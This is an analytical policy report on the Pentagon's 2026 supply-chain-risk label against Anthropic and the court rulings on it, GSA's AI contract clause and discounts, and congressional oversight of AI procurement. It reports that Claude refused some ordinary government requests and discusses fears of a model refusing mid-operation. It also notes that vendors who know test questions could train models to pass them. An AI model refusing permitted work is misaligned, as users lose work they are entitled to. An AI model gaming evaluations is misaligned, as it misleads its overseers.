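Hegseth had also skipped steps that Congress required. Before using Section 3252, a secretary must tell congressional committees which less drastic measures the Pentagon considered and why they would not work. In his six letters to the committees, Hegseth said only that no such measures were reasonably available. The law gave Congress a role at this step, but the committees do not seem to have asked for more information. Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, since the company could easily have corrected Michael's misunderstanding of how Claude works.

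Lin's account of the government's motive has a weakness. Hegseth set out the penalty on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and made it depend on whether Anthropic accepted the contract term. Anthropic's views may still have influenced him, since the company had already aired them in an essay and the press, but the ultimatum suggests that it could have avoided the penalty by signing. However, the Pentagon told the court that it worried about hidden changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", in which case signing would not have removed the supposed danger.

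The ruling did not protect Anthropic's limits as contract terms. The Pentagon remained free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. Lin also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The ruling for the Pentagon in Washington

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while the case continued. The judges described Anthropic's likely losses as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon gets vital technology during a war.

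Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the final opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They held that a supplier can create a supply chain risk under the 2018 Act by manipulating a product so that it will not do something, even if the supplier's intentions are noble. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

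Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. According to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the judges also noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The majority feared the much more serious case of an overly restricted model "shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

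The majority's other conclusions were almost the reverse of Lin's. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It also accepted that the matter was urgent enough for the Pentagon to act first and hear Anthropic afterwards. The judges thought an earlier hearing would have made no difference, because the company had since responded to the Pentagon's reasons and lost. In the majority's view, Hegseth did not have to study every possible use of Claude before making "a clean break".

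Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The words around "manipulate" in the 2018 Act include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so she thought Congress meant deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being called a national security threat.

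Henderson's reading seems more convincing for a company that announces its limits in advance. Major AI developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition could cover nearly any of them. At the May hearing, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but the government conceded in California that this is equally true of other suppliers' models. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had itself described the threats it had in mind. Still, the majority was right that an AI supplier differs from one that delivers a finished product, because the buyer depends on how the supplier trains each new version.

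The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. The courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted and whether it had time to hear from Anthropic before acting.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive. The designation under the 2018 Act remains in force in the meantime.

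### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon has a good democratic argument. Trump was elected and answers for how the armed forces fight, while Amodei was not elected. A supplier that can forbid a lawful operation influences military policy without answering to the public for the result. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, argues similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company supplying a critical system while reserving control over its lawful uses.

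There was also some evidence that Anthropic's limits could cause practical problems. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Officers can't wait for a company's answer in the middle of an attack. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, reportedly the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and the company took no action to stop the use. But a commander could reasonably worry about what the company would do next time. In Lawfare, Michael Endrias and Alan Rozenshtein found serious legal problems with the designation but agreed that Claude raised concerns about Anthropic's reliability as a supplier.

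These concerns justify changing suppliers, which Anthropic repeatedly offered to help with, but not banning Claude from civilian agencies or telling contractors to stop all business with the company. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so not everyone with military experience shared Hegseth's view of the danger.

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, a technical claim the Pentagon could test. On surveillance, the company argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law does not address. Agencies' purchases of data from brokers make this a strong argument. But whether to forbid such surveillance is a political question, and Anthropic has no special right to answer it. The company can also change its limits whenever it likes,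 as it did when it gave up most of its other limits.

OpenAI's approach leaves such questions to the law and the officials who apply it, while keeping some technical influence over what happens. This approach is easier to defend as democratic than a company veto, but its weakness is that the officials who want to use the system also interpret the law, often in secret. The amendments did at least show that OpenAI could get some changes without publicly breaking with the Pentagon.

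Tillipman thinks neither company's contract is the right place for these decisions. She calls the American approach "regulation by contract", because private agreements increasingly contain the rules on military AI. OpenAI rewrote important surveillance terms within three days of announcing its deal, under pressure from employees and customers. Neither Congress nor the people whom the Pentagon might monitor had a formal part in the process. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set the rules, and members introduced bills on the subject in 2026.

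A statute would cover every supplier and would still apply if the Pentagon changed its contracts. Courts could also enforce it, though secrecy would make that difficult. The main objection to relying on a statute is that Congress may not pass one. It has debated a ban on government purchases of Americans' data without a warrant since 2021 without passing one. Until Congress acts, a contract may be the only new limit available. That justifies writing the contract carefully, but not treating it as a permanent solution.

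### How much Anthropic's terms restrained the Pentagon

Anthropic's limits were in force for about two years, but it is hard to show that they prevented anything. The company says that its Pentagon contracts never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon announced a deal with another supplier on the same day it decided it no longer wanted the limits. Anthropic's refusal to drop them may have delayed the Pentagon somewhat and deprived it of a model it liked, but the Pentagon did not have to ask Congress for anything to change suppliers.

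The refusal had a clearer effect on OpenAI's agreement. Without it, there would probably have been no backlash, new surveillance clause or exclusion of the intelligence agencies. Public attention was the main reason for these changes, as it was when cities cancelled their Flock contracts. Residents of those cities could see the cameras and read the access logs, but the public can't check whether the Pentagon keeps to OpenAI's terms.

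A supplier has less leverage when the buyer has good substitutes, and the Pentagon had several. Altman expected at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, to tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." His prediction and Hegseth's remark about other vendors are not evidence of what Google or xAI signed, but they show why a company that insists on limits is in a weak position if it believes its rivals won't. The civilian purchasing clause proposed in 2026 would weaken that position further because the government would seek similar rights from every supplier.

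The D.C. Circuit's ruling has also made it riskier for suppliers to refuse the Pentagon's terms. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply chain risk. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Anthropic's public refusal is the main reason that outsiders know anything about these terms. If the next supplier objects only in private, Congress may not learn of the disagreement.

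## Discounted chatbots and the civilian AI contract clause, 2025 to 2026

The Pentagon's agreements with frontier AI developers were worth up to $200 million each, but civilian agencies got chatbots from some of the same companies for a dollar or less. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer, negotiated these prices through OneGov, a programme it started in April 2025 to deal directly with software companies on behalf of every agency.

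### Prices before and after renewal

OpenAI charged each agency $1 for a year's access, Google charged $0.47 per agency, and Anthropic charged $1 per user. All three offers were due to expire at the end of September 2026. That month, OpenAI signed a new agreement that runs through 2028 and charges agencies for what they use (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic extended its offer by a month and then also switched to usage prices, with a 40% discount and no minimum purchase. Google's offer ran out on 15 November, and by 18 November the company had extended it again (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

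President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but Judge Lin suspended the order in March. GSA announced its new agreement with the company eight months after Trump gave the order, which suggests that civilian agencies still wanted Claude.

An agency that moves from a nominal price to a 40% discount on usage prices can still face a much larger bill. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 employees used Claude for a year at $1 each, or $10,000. Under usage pricing, the agency pays for every token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. If each employee uses $20 worth of tokens a month at full price, the discounted bill is $12 each a month, or $1.44 million a year for the agency. The agency must then pay 144 times as much or take away a tool that staff rely on. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*,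 describes agencies as contending with "dependency on promotional pricing".

Usage-based prices are also hard to budget for. The analyst firm Gartner blames vendors for being unclear about how they count and bill tokens, and Forrester, another analyst firm, warns that a few heavy users can run up a disproportionate share of the cost. But an agency that pays by usage has a reason to ask what its staff use the model for.

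It is hard to tell how many officials took up the offers. GSA publicises savings instead, which had passed $1.6 billion by August 2026 (Robles, 2026, *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI*). That total covers the whole programme, including ordinary software. A saving also isn't worth much if the agency would never have bought the product at full price.

### Competition and review at 47 cents

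Federal officials can generally spend up to $15,000 without seeking competing offers, so an agency could accept Google's 47-cent offer without considering alternatives. Congress would not notice such a small amount in a budget either. The New Orleans council failed to notice Palantir's free software in much the same way, although GSA, unlike New Orleans, announced its deals.

The prices probably discouraged smaller competitors, which can't afford to give a product away in the hope of charging for it later. GSA signed its first direct OneGov contract with a small business, a Maryland firm called (US)AI, in October 2026, about 18 months after the programme began (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*). By then the federal health department had awarded Anthropic a contract without competition. The $1 offer may have had nothing to do with that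 award, but an agency can cite a supplier's familiarity with its systems as a reason to skip a competition, as ICE did with Palantir.

A low price does not exempt a chatbot from the budget office's safeguards for high-impact AI, but those safeguards depend on how an agency uses the system. After reviewers approve a chatbot for drafting emails, a caseworker can start asking it which benefit claims look suspicious.

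There is still a good case for OneGov. Agencies could try several companies' models side by side, and the first offers were short, so no agency had to commit for long. If the government is adopting AI too slowly, as Vaintrob argues, a cheap trial is a sensible remedy. It would work better if agencies had to decide before the trial ended what they would pay to continue and which uses they would allow.

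### Buying models without "ideological dogmas"

In July 2025 Trump also set conditions on the answers given by models the government buys. His executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" sets two "unbiased AI principles" for large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

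The budget office, OMB, followed in December with memorandum M-26-04, imposing documentation and disclosure duties on vendors and telling agencies to revise their purchasing policies. The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October 2026, as Harper reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). John Tenaglia, who heads its contracting policy, sent buyers three templates: a form for choosing which disclosures to require, wording for the invitation to bid, and wording for the contract. Compliance with the principles is mandatory, but each part of the department may adapt the wording to the risk. The guidance also acknowledges that a reseller will know less about a model than its developer.

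An elected president can reasonably decide what the government buys, and few people would want a benefits office's chatbot to campaign for a political party. But Congress did not vote on these principles, and officials have to judge for themselves what counts as ideological. The only example the order names is a cause associated with the president's opponents. The government's buying power could also change the answers the public gets, though nobody seems to have shown that it has.

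### Three versions of one clause

GSA tried to put these principles, along with rules on data and use, into a standard contract clause, 552.239-7001. It released the first public draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March, a week after Trump's order against Anthropic.

The draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Hegseth had demanded similar wording for military contracts in January. The system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", although the draft did not require vendors to retrain their models.

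Suppose an immigration office asked a chatbot to pick out likely protesters from social media posts. If a separate filter blocked the request under the vendor's surveillance policy, the vendor would have had to remove the filter. If the model itself declined because of its training, the vendor's obligation was unclear, since the draft prohibited the refusal but did not require the vendor to change the model. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) likewise treats the ban as a restriction on filters and other guardrails that operate while a model is in use.

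GSA published a much narrower draft on 17 June. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) compares it with the first draft. The final text came out on 28 September and took effect on 19 October.

| Provision | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All contracts for "AI capabilities" | LLMs that process government data, except in common commercial products | Purchases where an LLM is a material feature and handles government data, including office software |
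| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose | Purposes and scope of work in the contract or order | No reported change from June |
| Government data | Government owns it; vendors may not train models on it | Same | Adds protection for information about how the government uses the model |
| Political neutrality | Names DEI as a forbidden dogma | Keeps "unbiased AI principles" but drops DEI | "Reasonable efforts" to be accurate and objective |
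| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | Same | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for shutdown costs | No cap | Cap, after written notice and a chance to fix the problem | Cap of 25% of the order |

The final version of the clause probably kept the June limit on use. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes changes to the clause's scope, suspension terms and liability, but none to the licence. Tillipman and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) both welcomed the final version, and they are unlikely to have done so if GSA had restored the right to any lawful use.

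This limit requires an agency to describe a use in the contract or order before the licence covers it. That should slow function creep, because an office that bought a model to draft letters would need a new or amended order before using it to search for protesters, and the order would leave a record. But the limit doesn't forbid any particular use, and an agency's buyer can write that order without asking Congress.

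A vendor's own policy might not stop an agency from using its chatbot for surveillance. When the final clause applies, it overrides any conflicting vendor policy or terms of service, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A vendor's ban on surveillance doesn't conflict with an order that covers only letter-writing, but if the order covers surveillance, the agency could argue that its licence prevails. The vendor would then do better to refuse the order than to rely on its acceptable-use policy afterwards.

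The March draft and the final text both give vendors seven days to report certain changes to a model, such as weaker safety guardrails, more biased answers or worse performance. In the March draft, the seven days start when the vendor identifies the change, so an agency may already have used the altered model for some time. A model that gets better at identifying people in anonymous records would not obviously trigger a report, although that change could matter more to those people.

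Giving agencies access to the next model before they switch could fill part of this gap. Under the March draft, vendors were to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days with a new major version, or 15 days with a new minor one, before withdrawing the old version. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) praises the final clause for combining notice, access to the new model, and testing by the buyer, and recommends that private companies copy it.

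The government may test a model against its own benchmarks. The March draft allowed these tests at any time and let the government keep them secret, and the June draft still allowed unannounced tests with undisclosed benchmarks (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Secrecy has a sensible purpose, because a vendor that knows the questions can train its model to pass the tests.

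Tests are harder to defend when they cover political content. The final clause dropped the list of unbiased AI principles but still allows tests for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told FedScoop that she did not know exactly what the phrase meant, and worried that officials could use it to reject a vendor for content they disliked (Will, *‘Hallelujah’*, 2026). The government can also now suspend a model at any time, so it would not need to prove that the vendor had failed a test.

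### A rule issued as a deviation

GSA issued the final clause as a class deviation, adding it to a memo that Jeffrey Koses, its senior procurement executive, had first signed in January. In the memo, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, Koses (2026) tells GSA's buyers to follow the new wording instead of the published regulation. They may use a deviation immediately and must use it from its effective date. It stays in force until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, and GSA has not set dates for the rulemaking on AI.

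The process is fast, but the revisions are hard to follow because GSA does not plan to mark what it has changed in each part of the regulation. The memo encourages the public to use AI tools to compare the old and new wording.

Buyers may choose whether to add new wording to contracts they have already signed. This matters for GSA's agreement with OpenAI, which was reached more than five weeks before the clause took effect and lasts through 2028. GSA also planned a 6 November update to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalogue of contracts that agencies across the government buy from.

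### When the law requires public comment

Section 1707 of title 41 of the United States Code requires at least 30 days of public comment on procurement rules with significant effects outside the agency. Such rules also normally cannot take effect until 60 days after publication.

The rule does not cover minor changes. For instance, *Standardizing the Identification of Deviations in the General Services Administration Acquisition Regulation* explains that GSA took no comments when it standardised the wording that identifies its departures from the FAR. The AI clause looks very different, because Koses's memo describes the regulation it amends as containing policies with "a significant effect beyond the internal operating procedures of GSA", which is almost exactly the statutory test.

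GSA's first comment round would not have met that law's requirements. The agency released the March draft through its process for updating Schedule contracts, not as a rulemaking, according to JD Supra's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts*. It initially allowed 14 days for comments, then extended the deadline to 3 April, for a total of 28 days.

The second comment round was longer than the law requires. GSA published the June draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and took comments for 47 days. The final clause took effect 124 days after publication. GSA described the June notice only as a way to gather feedback before a "deviation and/or formal rulemaking", but the public got roughly the notice and chance to comment that section 1707 would have guaranteed. Measures issued under the law's exception for urgent cases are temporary, but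 this deviation has no end date.

### What the comments changed

GSA received more than 75 comments in the second round. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the clause and argued that the agency had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule. Nvidia objected that developers who publish their models for anyone to download would have to accept duties over government data they never see. Four civil society groups, including CDT and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, sent a joint letter criticising the unbiased AI principles.

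Several changes match what commenters asked for. The final clause passes duties down to subcontractors only if they handle government data, which was Nvidia's main point. It also waives the duty to pass on the foreign-control requirements when a model is fully open, but not when its developer publishes only the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. At a public session in July, Tillipman proposed a test for when information about government use deserves protection, and the final definition is very similar.

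The most important change came after the first round of public comment, when GSA replaced the licence for any lawful purpose with one tied to the contract. PSC, an association of government contractors that commented in both rounds, welcomed the narrower licence (PSC, 2026). If the June wording survived, this is the clearest example so far of public comment restraining the terms on which the government buys frontier AI. The Pentagon adopted its "any lawful use" policy without a comparable round of comments and did not later narrow it in this way.

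The comments may not fully explain the outcome. Vendors warned that they might sell to agencies outside GSA's contracts, a threat that would have mattered even if made in private. The Anthropic dispute had also made broad licences controversial by March. The clause had been in force for less than seven weeks by early December, so it is too soon to know whether agencies write narrow orders under it or list every use they can think of.

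Most of the commenters named in the press were suppliers, and most of the changes helped suppliers by lowering their potential costs, protecting their trade secrets and reducing the number of companies with duties under the clause. Suppliers and civil liberties groups happened to want the same thing on political neutrality and probably on the licence, but they have less reason to agree on whether an agency should tell people when it uses AI to make decisions about them.

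The clause mainly protects the government's data. Under the March draft, vendors' staff could view this data only when strictly necessary, had to log each access, and had to delete the data when the contract ended. These are good rules for keeping a citizen's tax or medical file away from an AI company, but they can also prevent the company from seeing misuse. The final text also protects records that reveal the government's "nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities, or methods". This makes sense as a defense against foreign spies, but it could discourage a vendor from publishing even rough figures on how immigration officers use its product.

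OMB's other rules cover some of what is missing, and the March draft required vendors to supply the documents an agency needs for its impact assessment. But under OMB's other rules, the agency itself decides whether a use is high-impact. The contract clause gives someone whose benefit claim goes through a chatbot some protection against the vendor's use of the file, but it does not appear to give that person a right to know that the agency used AI or to challenge the result.

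## Congress and access to information about AI contracts, 2026

GSA was able to rewrite its AI clause twice in seven months because no statute set the wording. Congress could set it by law, ban a product, attach conditions to an agency's money, or make officials and suppliers explain a contract. To use these powers well, members need to know what agencies are buying and on what terms. In November 2026 President Trump moved to control what contractors tell members of Congress.

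### The powers Congress has over a purchase

| Tool | What it does | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory ban | Forbids agencies to buy or use a product | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber |
| Appropriations rider | Forbids agencies to spend money on a stated purpose, usually for a year | The same |
| Reporting duty | Makes an agency tell committees about a purchase or waiver | The same |
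| Hearing | Questions officials and suppliers in public | A committee |
| Subpoena | Orders a person or company to testify or produce documents | A committee, or its chair alone if the rules allow |
| GAO audit | Examines an agency's records and publishes findings | Usually a committee's request |

Congress can bind an agency with a ban, a rider or a reporting duty, but the president can veto any of these. Riders are harder to veto than most laws because they are attached to the bills that fund the government. Congress can use hearings, subpoenas and audits without the president's signature. These can't stop a purchase, but they may embarrass an agency into dropping one.

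### Laws that changed what agencies used

The 2012 law that made airport body scanners show only a generic outline also changed which machines TSA used. One of TSA's two suppliers wrote the necessary software. The other, Rapiscan, could not finish by the final deadline of May 2013, so in January 2013 TSA ended Rapiscan's software contract and began removing the company's last 174 X-ray scanners from airports. Congress had set a deadline and a requirement that anyone could check by looking at the screen, so TSA could not easily have claimed to comply if it had not.

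A funding ban on Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon data-mining project, had a messier result. The Pentagon's research agency started the project in 2002 to find signs of terrorist planning in huge collections of travel, financial and other records. Congress first barred the Pentagon from using it on Americans without specific authorisation, then cut off its money in the defence appropriations act for 2004, and the office that ran it closed. But the same act let some of the tools continue for foreign intelligence, with the details in a classified annex. The journalist Shane Harris reported in National Journal in 2006 that several projects had moved to a research office at the National Security Agency under new names. The ban ended the public programme and narrowed the permitted uses, but most members of Congress could not easily follow what happened to the technology.

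Most outright bans on buying technology are based on where it comes from. Congress banned Kaspersky's security software from federal systems in 2017 and equipment from Huawei and Hikvision in 2018. In 2025 it told the Pentagon to exclude models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. These laws are fairly easy to apply because an agency mainly has to know who made the product, but they don't limit what the agency does with American products.

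### The order to contractors

On 20 November 2026, less than three weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trump signed an executive order on how contractors deal with congressional requests. The White House published it as Executive Order 14438, but House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) point out that an October order on housing costs already had that number, and that the correct one is 14439.

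In 2026, President Trump ordered federal contractors and subcontractors to immediately tell the White House and their agency about any congressional request concerning their work or communications with the executive branch. They must also obey instructions to withhold whatever the administration considers privileged. A company that does not comply could lose its contracts or be debarred from winning new ones. About 100,000 companies hold federal contracts, according to ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to coordinate with White House on congressional inquiries* (2026). Earlier in the week of the order, White House counsel Will Scharf had told agencies to get White House approval before their staff agreed to testify.

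The administration bases the order on executive privilege, the president's power to keep some internal communications from Congress and the courts. It argues that Congress may seek information only for a "valid legislative purpose" that does not intrude on core executive functions. According to Inquisitr's *Trump orders contractors to notify White House before responding to Congress* (2026), it also says Congress cannot receive privileged material, including exchanges between officials and contractors, until the executive branch has had a chance to claim the privilege. The administration further argues that if officials couldn't trust contractors to keep confidences, they would share less with them and important programmes would suffer.

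This is partly reasonable, since a privileged memo should keep its protection even if a contractor has a copy. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed the telephone company AT&T for letters in which the FBI had asked for help with warrantless wiretaps. AT&T was ready to hand them over, but the Justice Department sued to stop it. The D.C. Circuit heard the department's objections even though the letters belonged to a private company. The court first told the two sides to negotiate, and in 1977 it set a compromise that let congressional staff inspect a sample of the FBI's memos.

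In that case, however, the government had to persuade a judge. The new order lets the White House decide what is privileged, and a company that disagrees may lose its contracts before any court considers the claim. The constitutional scholar Steve Vladeck, in *264. Congressional Oversight Isn't a Crime* (2026), writes that civil disputes over subpoenas have always been the way to enforce the limits on Congress's power to investigate.

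The White House's *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026) also bases its penalties on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act, which lets presidents set purchasing policies that promote economy and efficiency. This is probably why the order includes a complaint that contractors duplicate the government's legal work. When President Biden used the same Act to require contractors' staff to be vaccinated against Covid-19, at least three federal appeals courts found that he had probably exceeded his authority under it. A company could argue that its answers to Congress have even less to do with efficient purchasing than vaccination does.

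Tillipman, the procurement lawyer, called the order "clearly unconstitutional" in an interview for *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* (Will, 2026). She added that whistleblower law protects people who report misconduct to Congress, but does not protect a contractor from losing its contract for complying with an oversight request. In her commentary *Trump's new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress' oversight authority* (2026), she says contractors must choose between risking the survival of their business now and facing contempt proceedings later.

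Defying a congressional subpoena is a crime, contempt of Congress, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. A contractor that obeys the White House rather than Congress is therefore unlikely to face charges while Trump is president. A later administration could still prosecute, since the government generally has five years to bring charges. Many companies would probably worry more about losing their contracts this year than about being prosecuted later.

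On 3 December, Representative Jamie Raskin and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who expect to chair oversight committees in January, wrote to Trump asking him to rescind the order. They called it witness intimidation and threatened a civil suit under RICO, a law against organised crime. They made one strong point, that the witness-tampering statute applies even when the testimony would be privileged. But the letter has little legal effect, because the government is generally not subject to RICO, according to the Associated Press' *Democrats ask Trump to rescind executive order on federal contractors* (2026). The letter also relies on a 1997 ruling that a sitting president can face civil suits, but that ruling concerned conduct before he took office. In 1982, the Supreme Court held that nobody can sue a president for damages over official acts.

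No contractor seems to have challenged the order in court by early December. Oracle, which supplies the Department of Veterans Affairs' health records system, may provide an early test. Its executives testified before committees of both chambers in the week of the order, and its co-founder Larry Ellison was due to testify on 10 December.

If a committee asked OpenAI for its full agreement with the Pentagon and the emails about the surveillance clause, OpenAI would have to notify the White House of both requests. The signed agreement should be hard to withhold as a confidential deliberation, because it records a final decision, though parts may be classified. The privilege claim would be stronger for the emails, which would show whether the two sides thought "consistent with applicable laws" weakened the clause. If the White House told OpenAI to withhold everything, the company would have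 to decide how much revenue to risk to help Congress understand the clause.

### Early access to frontier models

The government can also use a frontier model without buying it. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It allowed them back on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

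Giving the government early access to models affects oversight much as a free pilot or a gift does, although it is not procurement, since the government pays nothing and signs no purchase order. No competition takes place, no sum appears in a budget, and the rules on AI purchases don't apply. A developer considering a refusal knows that Commerce has already taken a rival's models off the market for 19 days, and it may also be hoping for federal contracts. Congress authorised export controls, but it did not vote for a system in which officials inspect American models before the public can use them.

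The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in early November that officials would not release details of the framework. There are good reasons for early testing, but they do not justify keeping the framework secret. Testing might reveal that a model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid, and finding out is worth a month's delay. Legislation could easily have taken longer than the threat allowed.

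Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, as it does for GSA's benchmarks, but secrecy is much harder to defend for the standards officials use when asking a company to delay a release. The public also needs to know whether an agency may use an unreleased model for its own operations during those 30 days. A contract would normally specify this, but a voluntary arrangement might leave it to an informal understanding.

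### Bills on military AI and surveillance

Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026 that Congress had required some reporting on military AI but had not decided which uses to allow. For example, existing law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees when it changes its policy on autonomous weapons, and to report every year until 2029 on the weapons it approves and deploys. Members will therefore learn about some weapons after the Pentagon has approved them, without having voted on them.

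| Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Reporting duties in force; no general statutory ban |
| DeepSeek models at the Pentagon | Banned by the 2025 defence act |
| Buying Americans' data without a warrant | No ban; the latest proposal is part of the Government Surveillance Reform Act |
| Military AI bills introduced in 2026 | None seems to have become law |
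| "Any lawful use" terms | No statute seems to restrict them |
| Annual defence bill | Still before Congress |

Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire with the current Congress. That makes the annual defence bill attractive to sponsors, because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. But members vote on hundreds of pages at once, much as Oakland's council approved its surveillance centre as one of 65 items, so a provision on military AI could become law with very little debate.

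Congress could limit what the Pentagon does under AI contracts without rewriting them. If it prohibited warrantless AI analysis of bulk data about Americans, the "any lawful use" terms that now give officials so much freedom would no longer cover that analysis, whichever company supplied the model. This would work only if the statute were precise, because officials would be the first to interpret it, often in secret.

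Rozenshtein would let Congress specify which AI systems the military may buy and what companies must or must not build into them. He warns against designing the rules around dislike of one administration. The Pentagon has put xAI's Grok on its classified networks, and a later president should be able to drop it if xAI refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. He also thinks reasonable people can disagree about how much automated surveillance is appropriate, or whether some autonomous weapons might reduce casualties, so Congress could decide to permit uses that Anthropic refused to allow. That outcome would be worse for Anthropic's position but more democratic than one reached through private negotiation.

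### What the new majority can do in January 2027

From January, Democrats will control the committees, so they will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican votes. They can also refuse to pass a spending bill that lacks a rider they want, at the risk of shutting down part of the government. Trump can veto any bill, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override a veto.

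They are less certain to use these powers on frontier AI. Government contracts are among their main targets, but much of their interest is in money going to companies linked to Trump's family. House Judiciary Committee Democrats list a dozen companies and people whose dealings they suspect the order is meant to hide. The list includes the chip designer Nvidia but none of the four developers that signed the Pentagon's 2025 agreements.

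Statutory bans and funding limits have the best record on technology purchases. They changed the airport scanners and ended the Total Information Awareness program. Congress has used a ban against foreign AI models, but has not yet used one to restrict how agencies use American models. Questions from individual members have sometimes worked. The Justice Department adopted its 2015 warrant policy for phone trackers after two senators pressed it, though news reports and lawsuits had already exposed the practice.

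Reporting requirements have worked less well because they depend on someone in Congress acting on the reports. No committee seems to have followed up on Hegseth's letters about Anthropic, which gave little explanation. A new committee chair could now ask for the missing explanation and for the terms of every Pentagon agreement with a frontier AI developer.

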